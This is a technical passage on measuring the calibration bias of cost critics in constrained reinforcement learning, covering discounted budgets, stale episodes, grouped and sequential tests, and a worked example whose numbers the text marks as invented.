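Running many episodes at a few checkpoints gives precise estimates of the bias, while running a few episodes at frequent checkpoints gives noisier estimates but tracks the bias through training. Both take many environment steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 100 episodes take 100,000 steps, which is half of what Wu and colleagues used to train an agent on PointButton2. Running ten such episodes every 1,000 training steps would take ten evaluation steps for each training step. In a simulator, the extra steps take only computing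 time, but on a physical robot they would also incur the costs being measured.

The bias measured at one checkpoint may not hold for other runs or for other stages of the same run. Cetin and Celiktutan ran two variants of Soft Actor-Critic on three simulated tasks and found that the bias varied with the task, the variant, the stage of training and the random seed. Their critics predicted reward, so the sizes of the biases do not carry over to cost critics, but there is no obvious reason to expect the bias of cost critics to vary less.

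They also had to adjust the predictions before comparing them, using the log-probabilities of the actions taken. Soft Actor-Critic adds a bonus for varied actions to its reward critic's target, so the raw output predicts reward plus that bonus. The cost target in Wu and colleagues' algorithm contains only the cost and the next prediction, so it needs no correction. But a critic that has perfectly learned the artificial cost in Gao and colleagues' method should predict more than the real cost, so it's worth reading the code for the training target before interpreting any gap.

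### Discounted predictions and undiscounted budgets

To convert a budget $d$ to the critic's discounted scale, suppose that a policy spends exactly that budget at an even rate over $H$ steps. Each step then costs $d/H$ on average, and the discounted cost from the start is

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{H}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $d = 25$, $H = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives a converted budget of 2.50. Simsir and colleagues found the formula in the released code of ALGD, another constrained method, and applied it to all ten of their tasks. On the two tasks where the robot drives in a circle, ALGD repeated each action for four simulator steps, so an episode contained only 250 decisions and the converted budget was 9.19. Using 2.50 on those tasks would have made the limit almost four times too strict.

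The formula is only for converting a budget, and only when costs arrive evenly. For realized costs there is no need to assume anything about timing, because step 4 of the rollout check discounts each recorded cost directly. The timing can matter enormously. Each policy in this table spends 25 hazard steps per 1,000-step episode:

| When the 25 hazard steps occur | Discounted cost from the start | Average over all visited states |
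|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the episode | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| In the first 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.30 |
| In the last 25 steps | 0.001 | 2.50 |

All three policies are exactly on budget, but their discounted costs from the start range from nearly zero to 22.2. A policy could go far over budget late in the episode and still satisfy a limit of 2.50 on discounted cost from the start. A checkpoint report therefore needs the undiscounted realized cost to judge the policy against the budget, and the discounted realized cost to judge the critic.

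### Which states and which estimate

The two columns of the table differ even though no critic is involved. Averaging predictions over start states but realized costs over all visited states would make a perfect critic appear to overestimate by 21.9 in the second row and underestimate by 2.5 in the third. Taking the difference at each state before averaging, as in step 5, avoids this error.

Wu and colleagues describe how they obtained the realized cost for their bias curves, but not the states over which they averaged the predictions. The replay-buffer average that drives their multiplier is also an upper confidence bound, or UCB, which adds $k$ times the standard deviation of several critics to their mean. This number can therefore differ from the realized cost for reasons that have nothing to do with calibration. Write $\bar Q$ for the mean of the critics, and let the subscripts "fresh"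 and "buffer" denote averages over new rollouts and over the replay batch. Then

$$\text{UCB}_{\text{buffer}} - G_{\text{fresh}} = \underbrace{(\bar Q_{\text{fresh}} - G_{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{critic bias}} + \underbrace{(\bar Q_{\text{buffer}} - \bar Q_{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{different states and actions}} + \underbrace{(\text{UCB}_{\text{buffer}} - \bar Q_{\text{buffer}})}_{\text{deliberate margin}}.$$

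The left side is the error in the value used to update the multiplier, and only the first term on the right is the critic's bias. If the three terms are −0.8, −0.3 and +1.1, they sum to zero and the update uses the correct value, but a change in any one term would make that value wrong.

Papers use "the cost estimate" for both the UCB and the mean, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose four critics predict 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 for a state where the realized cost averages 2.2. Their mean is 1.90 and their standard deviation is 0.22. With $k = 2$, the UCB is 2.35, so it is 0.15 too high, while the mean is 0.30 too low.

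For their final method, Wu and colleagues plot the UCB minus the realized cost, so a curve above zero does not mean that their critics overestimate. They also plot the critics' standard deviation and set $k = 0.5$ on both tasks, so a reader can subtract half the standard deviation from the curve to recover the bias of the mean. By the end of training, the standard deviation had decayed towards zero and the UCB had approached the realized cost, so the mean must have approached it too.

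### Time limits and action noise

Most simulated episodes stop at a fixed time limit, even though the robot could have carried on. Some implementations therefore let the critic bootstrap past the limit, so it predicts the cost of continuing indefinitely. The recorded costs still stop at the limit, so for states near the end, the realized cost is too low to compare with the prediction.

If hazard steps occur at an even rate of 0.025, a perfect critic of this kind predicts 2.50 in every state. The recorded costs amount to only 1.58 when 100 steps are left, and they average 2.25 over the whole episode. Comparing the critic with this average therefore makes a perfect critic look 0.25 too high and hides an underestimate of the same size. The distortion is worse in shorter episodes. In the 250-decision circle tasks, a policy that exactly meets the budget incurs a cost of 0.1 per decision, so the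 critic should predict 10, but the recorded costs average 6.4.

The remedy is to count all the costs through the end of the episode but start no comparisons in the last few hundred steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, costs more than 458 steps ahead carry about 1 percent of the total weight, so roughly the first 540 steps of a 1,000-step episode are safe starting points. A 250-decision episode has none, so test episodes have to run past the usual limit. Filling in the missing costs with the critic's own predictions would defeat the purpose, because the critic's error would then affect both the predicted and the realized cost.

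If the critic does treat the time limit as termination, the recorded costs are complete and every state can stay in the comparison. The opposite mismatch can occur when an episode terminates before the time limit. When Simsir and colleagues ran Wu and colleagues' method, they masked termination in the cost target on Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d, so the predicted costs continued past a fall. Because a rollout records no costs after a fall, a critic trained on this target should predict more than the realized cost whenever a fall is likely.

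Soft Actor-Critic and PPO learn from randomly sampled actions, but evaluation code often turns the randomness off, which changes the policy being tested. Simsir and colleagues ran 20 deterministic episodes at each evaluation and compared their costs with those of the training episodes. They found that the two could differ appreciably and published both sets of curves.

Realized cost should be measured with sampled actions, because the critic predicts the cost of the stochastic policy. A deterministic test, which uses the policy's average action, will usually record less cost when a robot passes close to a hazard, because it leaves out the random deviations that sometimes take the robot inside. This makes an underestimating critic look more accurate than it is. A deterministic test can also record more cost. For example, if a policy swerves left or right around a hazard with equal probability,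 its average action goes straight through. A deterministic test is still useful for estimating the agent's cost after training if the agent will run deterministically then.

### Why training episodes can be out of date

Episodes collected during training have known costs, but they are a poor substitute for fresh rollouts because the policy may change many times before an episode ends. In Simsir and colleagues' runs on a car navigation task, the policy network received one update for every two steps of data, so an episode of 1,000 steps spans at least 500 versions of the policy. The multiplier in those runs used an average over the last ten batches of completed episodes.

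Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, examine an extreme case. They run at least 2,000 copies of the environment at once and update the policy after every 10 steps in each, so a 1,000-step episode spans 100 updates. If all the copies start together, they also finish together, and no episode finishes during the 99 updates in between. A simple implementation reuses the last completed episode for those updates.

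They object that the cost of a completed episode includes costs from actions that earlier policies chose, and that those actions also determined the states from which the current policy had to continue. For instance, an earlier, less safe policy might have left the robot surrounded by hazards, and the current policy would then incur costs on the way out that it would have avoided if it had controlled the robot from the start.

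The first problem can completely hide a critic's lag. Suppose the policy's expected cost rises by 0.05 hazard steps at each update. An episode that spans 100 updates averages over all of them, so when it ends, its total is about 2.5 below the current policy's expected cost. A critic that also trails by 2.5, as in the earlier lag example, matches this total. Just before the next episode finishes, the stored total is about 7.5 too low, and the same critic appears to overestimate by 5.

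Lim and Yoo's solution is to start groups of environments at different points of the episode. With 2,000 environments and 10-step segments, there are 100 groups of 20, and together they cover all 1,000 steps at every update. The sampled-cost estimate adds up the average cost of each segment:

$$\hat J_{\text{sampled}} = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \frac{1}{E_m} \sum_{e \in \text{group } m}\ \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} c_{e,\,mK+k}.$$

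Here $M$ is the number of groups, $E_m$ the number of environments in group $m$, and $K$ the segment length. If each segment averages 0.25 hazard steps, the estimate is 25. The current policy chose every action in the sum, which solves the first problem. The second remains because earlier policies still influenced where most segments begin. Lim and Yoo added a learned correction for this, but the correction alone had little effect on realized costs in their tests.

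Their critic-value estimate instead averages $\hat V_c$ over all the states in the same batch and compares the result with a limit on the critic's scale. It also describes the current policy only as well as the critic does. They trained CPO with each estimate, using eight random seeds and a cost limit of 25, and obtained these average costs at the end of training:

| Task and number of environments | Latest finished episode | Sampled cost | Critic value |
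|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 2,000 | 55.5 | 27.1 | 29.6 |
| Point robot, 8,000 | – | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| Point robot, 32,000 | – | 25.1 | 26.8 |
| Car robot, 2,000 | 65.9 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| Car robot, 8,000 | – | 26.5 | 29.8 |

Reusing the latest episode led to more than twice the permitted cost. Staleness may not explain all of the excess, because these runs also started all the environments together, so each batch covered only a narrow part of the episode. The comparison between the other two columns is less confounded. Costs were higher with the critic-value estimate in every row, and they also varied more. None of these runs used the tightened budget that Lim and Yoo tested separately.

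Lim and Yoo attribute the less reliable control to critic error, which is plausible, since their critics learned from bootstrapped targets over short segments. But the two estimates would differ even with a perfect critic, because one adds up costs over an episode and the other averages over visited states. Suppose the limit on the critic's scale was 2.50 and the critic learned costs only up to the end of the episode. The critic's estimate for a policy with 25 evenly spread hazard steps would then average 2.25, as in the earlier table, and would reach 2.50 only at 27.7 steps. The difference in steps is about the size of the excess in the last column. Lim and Yoo do not report the critic's bias, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

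Fresh episodes from a frozen checkpoint avoid both problems with training episodes, because one policy chooses every action and every episode begins from the environment's starting conditions.

### A worked checkpoint

Suppose the hazard robot has four cost critics with $\gamma = 0.99$, which bootstrap past the time limit. All their raw predictions lie between 0.1 and 11, so the checkpoint passes the range check. In 100 fresh episodes with sampled actions, the robot averages 32 hazard steps, evenly spread. With deterministic actions it averages 27, and the latest completed training episodes averaged 26.

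The mean of the four critics averages 2.40 over the first 540 steps of the fresh episodes. Their standard deviation averages 0.5, so a UCB with $k = 0.5$ averages 2.65. We assume these predictions are the same in every test so that the table's rows are comparable. Realized costs are discounted and computed from each of the first 540 steps, unless otherwise noted in a row.

| Comparison | Predicted | Realized | Apparent bias |
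|---|---|---|---|
| Mean critic, fresh episodes, sampled actions | 2.40 | 3.19 | −0.79 |
| Undiscounted realized cost | 2.40 | 32.0 | −29.6 |
| Final steps included as starting points | 2.40 | 2.88 | −0.48 |
| Deterministic actions | 2.40 | 2.70 | −0.30 |
| Latest training episodes | 2.40 | 2.60 | −0.20 |
| UCB instead of the mean | 2.65 | 3.19 | −0.54 |
| UCB, deterministic actions, final steps included | 2.65 | 2.43 | +0.22 |

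The first row gives the measurement to report. If hazard steps are spread evenly over an episode, each one adds 0.1 to the discounted cost, so a bias of −0.79 corresponds to about 8 hazard steps per episode. Apart from the mistake with units, every error in the table makes the critic look better than it is. The last row combines three of them, which together make a clear underestimate look like an overestimate.

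The bias's effect on training depends on which cost estimate the algorithm uses to update the multiplier. With the mean critic, the multiplier falls even though the robot is 7 hazard steps over budget, because the estimate is below the discounted budget of 2.50. With the UCB of 2.65, the multiplier correctly rises, but only about a fifth as fast as it would with the realized cost, because 2.65 corresponds to an excess of 1.5 hazard steps.

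## Testing calibration across states, in the tail and over training

A critic with an average bias of zero can still predict too little cost in the most dangerous states. Suppose that the hazard robot spends 10 percent of its steps near hazards and the rest on open floor, and that the rollout check from the previous section gives these discounted costs:

| States | Share of steps | Predicted | Realized | Bias |
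|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near hazards | 10% | 5.3 | 8.0 | −2.7 |
| Open floor | 90% | 1.8 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| All | 100% | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0 |

A multiplier that depends on the critic's level would receive the correct value here, but the policy would still go wrong. Moving from open floor to the edge of a hazard adds 6.5 to the expected cost, but the critic predicts an increase of only 3.5, so the policy is penalized about half as much as it should be for approaching a hazard.

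A partly trained network often makes this kind of error because its predictions tend to lie too close to the overall average. The data from the rollout check are enough to detect it.

### Grouping states by their prediction

A tester can sort the visited states by predicted cost, cut the list into groups of equal size, and compare the mean prediction with the mean realized cost in each group. A critic passes if the states with prediction $q$ have realized costs that average $q$. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap weighted by group size:

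$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar Q_k - \bar G_k\big|.$$

If the groups are the two kinds of state in the example, the ECE is $0.1 \times 2.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.54$, although the average bias is zero. The absolute value removes the sign, so a report should also give the signed bias of each group.

Sampling noise makes the ECE positive even for a perfect critic. Suppose 100 episodes contribute one state each, the tester splits the states into five groups of 20, and realized costs scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 4. Each group mean then has a standard error of 0.89, and a perfect critic would have an ECE of about 0.71 on average, so a measured value of 0.54 would be no evidence against the critic.

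Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an estimator that removes this inflation. Applied to realized costs, it multiplies each state's own error by the mean error of the other states with similar predictions:

$$\widehat{\text{Cal}}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(G_i - \hat Q_i\big)\big(\bar G_{-i} - \hat Q_i\big),$$

where $\bar G_{-i}$ is the average realized cost in state $i$'s group without state $i$. The noise in the two factors is independent, so it averages to zero. Their analysis also suggests using about as many groups as the cube root of the number of observations, which means five groups for 100 episodes and ten for 1,000.

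A critic that predicted 2.15 everywhere in the example would pass the grouped test with perfect calibration, but it would not help the policy avoid hazards. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a predictor that always outputs the average success rate. Constant predictions can also be badly calibrated. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of language models that use tools, a critic trained without a warm-up phase predicted a success probability of about 0.5 for every question and had an ECE of 0.238, compared with 0.043 in the paper's main result.

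Errors can also cancel within a group. Suppose half the states with a predicted cost of 4.0 are narrow gaps, where the realized cost is 6.0, and half are wide passages, where it is 2.0. The group's average realized cost matches the prediction, but the policy treats the gaps as less costly than they are. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) proves more generally that if a controller's sensitivity to the forecast varies within a group, errors can average zero in every group and still push the controller in a consistent direction. The remedy is to repeat the comparison with states grouped by something other than the prediction, such as distance to the nearest hazard, speed, or time since the episode began.

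### Regressing realized on predicted cost

A regression condenses the comparison into two numbers:

$$G_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \hat Q_i + \text{noise}.$$

A calibrated critic has an intercept $\beta_0$ of 0 and a slope $\beta_1$ of 1. The line through the two kinds of state in the example has a slope of $6.5/3.5 = 1.86$ and an intercept of −1.84. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together, and a slope below 1 means that they are too far apart. The intercept describes a state with a prediction of zero, so it can be negative, as it is here, even when the average bias is zero.

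Realized cost has to be the dependent variable in the regression. Regressing predictions on realized costs would give a slope well below 1 even for a perfect critic, because realized costs contain outcome noise. If a perfect critic predicted 8.0 and 1.5 in the example and outcomes had a standard deviation of 4 around those values, the slope of this reversed regression would be 0.19.

A fitted line can also have a slope near 1 when the critic's error is curved, for example when it predicts too little at both ends of its range and too much in the middle. Plotting the group means alongside the line helps show this kind of error.

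Neither of these tests measures the slope that drives the policy update, which is the difference in cost between actions in the same state. If the simulator can restore a saved state, the tester can measure this difference by starting many episodes from that state, forcing a different first action in each half, and then letting the policy continue. In the earlier comparison of driving through a hazard with going around it, the average realized costs should differ by 4. With 100 episodes per action and a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of that difference is 0.57, small enough to show that a critic predicting a saving of only 0.5 is wrong.

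### States that precede a cost

Averaging bias over the 50 steps before every hazard entry makes even a perfect critic appear to underestimate cost severely. A tester may choose those steps because underestimation does the most harm shortly before a cost, but this selects visits by their outcome. For example, if a state leads to a cost of 10 one time in ten and otherwise to no cost, the correct prediction is 1. The selected visits are the ones where the cost followed, so their realized cost is 10 and the apparent bias is −9.

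A sound version of the test defines the group by facts available at the time of the prediction. The tester uses one batch of episodes to find states that costs tend to follow, such as those where the agent is within half a metre of a hazard and moving towards it. The tester then measures the bias in a second batch over every visit to such states, including visits where no cost followed. If the simulator can be restored to a saved state, the tester can instead rerun the policy many times from each state that preceded a cost and average the new outcomes.

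There is little evidence that disagreement between several critics shows where their cost estimates are wrong. *BCPPO* (2026), which presents a constrained version of PPO, compared the spread of its cost critics with their absolute error against realized cost and found a rank correlation of −0.030. The spread also barely helped to identify the largest tenth of errors, scoring 0.520 where guessing scores 0.5. Part of this failure comes from measuring each error against the outcome of a single episode, because noise in that outcome would hide even a good indicator of critic error. The result still doesn't support using ensemble spread as an easier substitute for realized costs.

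### Coverage of predicted quantiles

Some critics predict the distribution of future cost instead of its mean. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, trained one for walking robots that outputs 32 quantiles of discounted cost, at the probability levels

$$u_i = \frac{i - 1/2}{32}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 32.$$

They used it to choose training conditions rather than to constrain the policy, but the same test applies to any critic of this type. The share of realized costs at or below the $i$-th predicted quantile should equal $u_i$. The highest level is 0.984, so about 16 of 1,000 independent realized costs should exceed the top quantile. If 60 do, the predicted tail is too low. With 100 episodes, the expected number is only 1.6, too few for a useful test. The top of the distribution matters most here because Ovinnikov and colleagues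 estimate tail risk from the two highest quantiles alone.

Zero-cost episodes can make a critic with perfect quantiles look miscalibrated at low quantile levels. If 60 percent of the episodes from some state have no cost, the true 0.3 quantile is zero, and 60 percent of outcomes lie at or below it rather than the expected 30 percent. The comparison should therefore start at levels above the share of zero-cost outcomes.

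Poor coverage can come from a wrong mean or a wrong spread. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward critics on the simulated runner HalfCheetah produced intervals that were meant to contain 80 percent of returns but contained only 0 to 5 percent. Subtracting the means from both predictions and outcomes raised coverage to 92 to 97 percent. The intervals were therefore too wide as well as in the wrong place, but a tester who looked only at the raw coverage would probably have widened them further.

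Good overall coverage can hide poor coverage near hazards, just as a zero average bias can. If 90 percent of outcomes come from open floor and 10 percent from near hazards, and the shares falling below the predicted 0.95 quantile are 99 percent on open floor and 60 percent near hazards, the overall share is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 95.1$ percent. Computing coverage within each group as well would reveal the difference. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) reports the average length of its intervals beside their coverage, which is useful because a wide enough interval covers every outcome.

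### Why a low temporal-difference error does not prove calibration

Training code usually logs the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between a prediction and its bootstrapped target. Its average for a given state and action is the Bellman error. A low Bellman error shows that the critic's predictions are consistent with one another, but they can all still be wrong.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, give the exact relation. If $\Delta$ is the error in a predicted value and $\epsilon$ is the Bellman error, then

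$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

Value errors of the same sign at successive states partly cancel in the Bellman error, so a uniform bias appears there multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the same factor as in the lag calculation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a bias of 100 produces a Bellman error of 1. An average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

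The worked checkpoint in the previous section had a bias of −0.79. If that bias were uniform, it would shift each TD error by 0.0079. If the TD errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 for other reasons, their mean square is 0.09, and the bias adds 0.00006 to it, which is too little to notice on a training curve.

Missing data can hide an error of any size. For example, if the stored transitions lead up to a new shortcut but include none from the shortcut itself, a critic that predicts zero both before and on the shortcut has no TD error on any stored transition, whatever the shortcut's true cost. Complete data do not fully solve the problem. When the same team trained value functions on a million transitions from the policy under test, the method that directly minimized Bellman error achieved the lowest Bellman error, but the methods' ranking by Bellman error did not match their ranking by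 accuracy.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates its cost critics using Bellman residuals, which do not establish whether the predictions match realized costs.

Van der Laan and Kallus propose a grouped version of the Bellman check. They compare the average prediction in each group with the average bootstrapped target, and they reweight stored data to represent the policy under test. This avoids collecting new episodes, but a uniform bias is again multiplied by $1-\gamma$ in the measured gap, and they describe the criterion as a minimal requirement. On a standard Hopper dataset, recalibration reduced the Bellman calibration error to 79 percent of its original value, but the error in the policy's estimated value only fell to 98 percent of its original value.

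Francis-Meretzki and colleagues approach calibration from the side of outcomes. They study robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into actions, and they train a separate predictor $f$ of whether the current episode will succeed. Their sequential Brier score at step $t$ is

$$\text{BS}(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h_t) - Y)^2\big],$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is the sum of a calibration term and a term for how well the predictions separate successes from failures. They prove that the true value function minimizes it, which justifies training the predictor with TD targets. On unseen tasks with a real WidowX arm, TD training lowered the score of a predictor that used only action probabilities from 0.344 to 0.192. The gain was not universal, and for one predictor and robot policy the score rose from 0.148 to 0.163.

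These experiments used fixed policies, and every calibration episode had a known outcome, so neither lag nor stale data affected the predictor. Comparing predictions with outcomes showed that TD training can produce well-calibrated predictions under those conditions. A low TD loss would not have been enough to show this.

It is useful to check a cost critic at several points within an episode. If the critic is undiscounted, the tester can add the cost so far to the predicted remaining cost at 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent of the episode, and compare each sum with the final total. For a separate predictor of budget violations, the outcome $Y$ can be 1 when the episode's cost exceeds 25. Its Brier score needs a baseline, because even a predictor that gives the true probabilities scores badly when violations are largely random. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) splits the Brier score of a success critic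 into the critic's squared error and the unavoidable uncertainty in the outcome.

### The tail, and how many episodes are enough

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how unevenly episode costs are spread. They ran 100 fresh episodes for each trained policy, with deterministic actions and a budget of 25, and computed the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10 percent. On PointGoal1, a task like the running example, they obtained these averages over three training runs per algorithm, or four for PPO-Lagrangian:

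| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO had a mean cost within the budget. The worst tenth of its episodes still averaged 139, more than five times the limit of 25, and its return shows that it made little progress on the task. Each tail figure is based on ten episodes per run, so the exact ranking deserves little weight, but the gap between the tail costs and the limit is far too large to be due to chance.

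CPO's critic could have been accurate despite these results, because episode costs can have a long tail even when the critic predicts mean cost correctly and the policy satisfies CPO's constraint. Passing the coverage test wouldn't show that a distributional critic captures this tail either. Tetteh and Fleming point out that such a critic estimates discounted cost from a given state and action, while the tail is of undiscounted episode totals. When they tried stronger constraints on PointGoal1, including quantile critics, none of the policies they measured brought the worst tenth of episodes within the budget. Several methods did so on simulated locomotion tasks.

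The CPO figures also help with planning a calibration test, because they imply a minimum spread. If the worst tenth averages 120 above the mean, the other nine tenths must average 13.3 below it. Those two groups alone give a variance of $0.1 \times 120^2 + 0.9 \times 13.3^2 = 1{,}600$, so the standard deviation of episode cost is at least 40. The standard error of a mean over $n$ independent episodes is then

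$$\text{SE} = \frac{40}{\sqrt n},$$

which is 4 for 100 episodes and about 1.3 for 1,000. With 100 episodes, a measured mean of 19 is only 1.5 standard errors below the budget.

The same spread limits how precisely a critic's bias can be estimated. At 0.1 of discounted cost per hazard step, an episode-cost standard deviation of 40 becomes about 4 on the critic's scale, so the bias estimated from 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.4. The bias of −0.79 from the worked checkpoint is about two standard errors from zero, with a 95 percent interval from −1.57 to −0.01. An 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of size $\delta$ at the 5 percent level requires roughly $(2.8 \times 4/\delta)^2$ episodes. This is about 200 for a bias of 0.79 and more than 12,000 for a bias of 0.1, which is equivalent to one hazard step per episode.

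Measuring the rate of rare violations also takes large samples. A policy that violates the constraint in 1 percent of episodes still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

The sample size in all of these formulas is the number of episodes, because steps from one episode share much of their noise. Treating the 54,000 differences from the first 540 steps of 100 episodes as independent could make the standard error up to $\sqrt{540} \approx 23$ times too small. A tester can average the differences within each episode and compute the standard error from those 100 averages. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) instead draws a single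 random state from each episode.

Tabbara and colleagues score only the dangerous error, the amount by which a learned function overestimates safety. The equivalent for costs is $\max(0,\, G - \hat Q)$. Their system is deterministic, so the score measures error in the function. When costs are random, the score also reflects chance, so a large value in one state is weak evidence of error in the critic. They also warn that their statistical guarantee can fail when the deployed policy behaves differently from the one that supplied the calibration data. This mismatch can arise during training because the policy changes at every update.

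### Repeating the check over training

Pooling all checkpoints into one test can hide drift. A critic that lags behind changing costs might underestimate them by 1.0 while they rise and overestimate them by 1.0 while they fall, and these errors average to zero. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends monitoring calibration over time for a similar reason.

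Checkpoints should be closest together where the policy's cost changes fastest, because lag is largest there. A workable rule is to save one whenever the cost of training episodes has changed by about 5 hazard steps since the last checkpoint, and at a fixed maximum interval otherwise. The environment steps needed for evaluation limit the number of checkpoints. Evaluating twenty checkpoints for 200 episodes each takes 4 million steps, twenty times as many as a 200,000-step off-policy run.

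Every checkpoint needs new episodes with new random layouts. Reusing layouts makes two policies easier to compare, but an unrepresentative set would shift every point on the chart in the same direction, which would look like a persistent bias.

The chart plots the bias at each checkpoint with its confidence interval, and the tester must choose an alarm rule in advance. If the tester raises an alarm whenever a checkpoint fails a test at the 5 percent level, a perfectly calibrated critic has a 64 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm over 20 independent checkpoints. Dividing the 5 percent by 20 fixes this, and an alarm then requires an underestimate of at least 2.8 standard errors at a single checkpoint. But the tester has to know the number of checkpoints beforehand, and a modest bias that persists for the whole run may never trigger the alarm.

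Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use e-values to avoid fixing the length of the evaluation in advance. An e-value is a non-negative statistic with an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, so a large one is evidence against them. For a cost critic, let $z_k$ be the underestimate at checkpoint $k$ divided by its standard error. A simple version is

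$$E_k = \exp\!\big(\theta z_k - \tfrac12\theta^2\big), \qquad M_k = E_1 \times E_2 \times \cdots \times E_k,$$

with $\theta > 0$ fixed before training. If the critic never underestimates, the chance that the running product $M_k$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often the tester looks. This holds only approximately, since it treats $z_k$ as normally distributed and episode costs have long tails. A value of $\theta = 1$ is most sensitive to biases of about one standard error.

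The product should gain one factor per checkpoint, not one per step. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simply multiplying the factors is no longer valid when outcomes arrive after later forecasts have been made. This applies to the realized cost of a step, which becomes known only later in the episode.

Testing five groups of states separately at each checkpoint further increases the chance of a false alarm. The simplest approach is to let the overall bias trigger the alarm and use the group comparison for diagnosis. A tolerance also helps, since no critic is exact and with enough episodes the test will detect any error. If an underestimate of 0.2 is acceptable, the tester subtracts 0.2 from the underestimate before computing $z_k$.

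### Separating lag from lasting error

The tester cannot tell from an alarm why the critic is wrong. To check whether the critic is only lagging behind the policy, the tester freezes the policy, keeps training the critic on fresh data from that policy, and tracks the bias. If lag is the cause, the bias shrinks because the critic's target is now fixed.

How long this takes depends on the share of the gap each update closes. The gap halves in 34 updates at 2 percent per update, and in about 3,500 at the 0.02 percent from the earlier bootstrapping example. If a test stopped after 500 updates, the lag at the slower rate would look like a lasting error.

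Freezing the policy also means that every later version of the critic can be tested on the same held-out episodes. The noise in the episodes' realized costs is then common to all the measurements, so changes in the critic's bias can be estimated much more precisely than the level of the bias.

The tester can narrow down the cause further with two variations: training one copy of the critic on the old replay buffer instead of fresh data, and fitting a new network of the same size directly to realized costs, without bootstrapping.

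| Result with the policy frozen | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The gap closes on fresh data and on the old buffer | The critic lagged behind the policy |
| The gap closes only on fresh data | The old buffer represents the policy poorly |
| The gap stays, but a direct fit to realized costs removes it | Something is wrong with the bootstrapped target |
| The gap stays even with a direct fit | The network or its inputs are inadequate, or the comparison mixes scales |

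The gap may also close because a frozen policy can no longer shift toward actions whose costs the critic underestimates. The bias chart can help distinguish this selection effect from lag, because the bias from lag changes sign when costs fall, while selection keeps pushing the bias downwards.

### An invented run of five checkpoints

The following numbers are invented. An off-policy agent trains on the hazard task with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a converted budget of 2.50, and updates its multiplier from the critic's mean prediction. At each checkpoint an engineer draws one state from each of 200 fresh episodes. The differences have a standard deviation of 4, so the bias has a standard error of 0.28. The engineer set $\theta = 1$ and an alarm threshold of 20 before training.

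| Checkpoint | Hazard steps per episode | Realized | Predicted | Bias | $z_k$ | $M_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.20 | 1.05 | −0.15 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.90 | 1.55 | −0.35 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.70 | 2.15 | −0.55 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 31 | 3.10 | 2.50 | −0.60 | 2.1 | 46 |
| 5 | 31 | 3.10 | 2.51 | −0.59 | 2.1 | 226 |

The alarm goes off at checkpoint 4. Separate tests at each checkpoint, corrected for five looks, would have required a $z_k$ of 2.33 and would not have raised an alarm. So far the pattern fits lag, because the bias grew while costs rose. The engineer lets the run continue to checkpoint 5 to see whether the bias fades now that costs have levelled off, and it doesn't. The agent has settled about 6 hazard steps over budget, and at that level the critic's prediction matches the converted budget almost exactly.

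Grouping the 200 states at checkpoint 5 into fifths puts nearly all of the error in one place:

| Group by prediction | Predicted | Realized | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.60 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Second | 1.10 | 1.1 | 0.00 |
| Third | 1.80 | 1.9 | −0.10 |
| Fourth | 2.90 | 3.0 | −0.10 |
| Highest fifth | 6.15 | 9.0 | −2.85 |

A line through the group means has a slope of 1.54. Outcomes vary most in the highest group, with a standard deviation of 8, so the bias across its 40 states has a standard error of 1.26. That group's bias of −2.85 is therefore suggestive but not conclusive after correcting for testing five groups.

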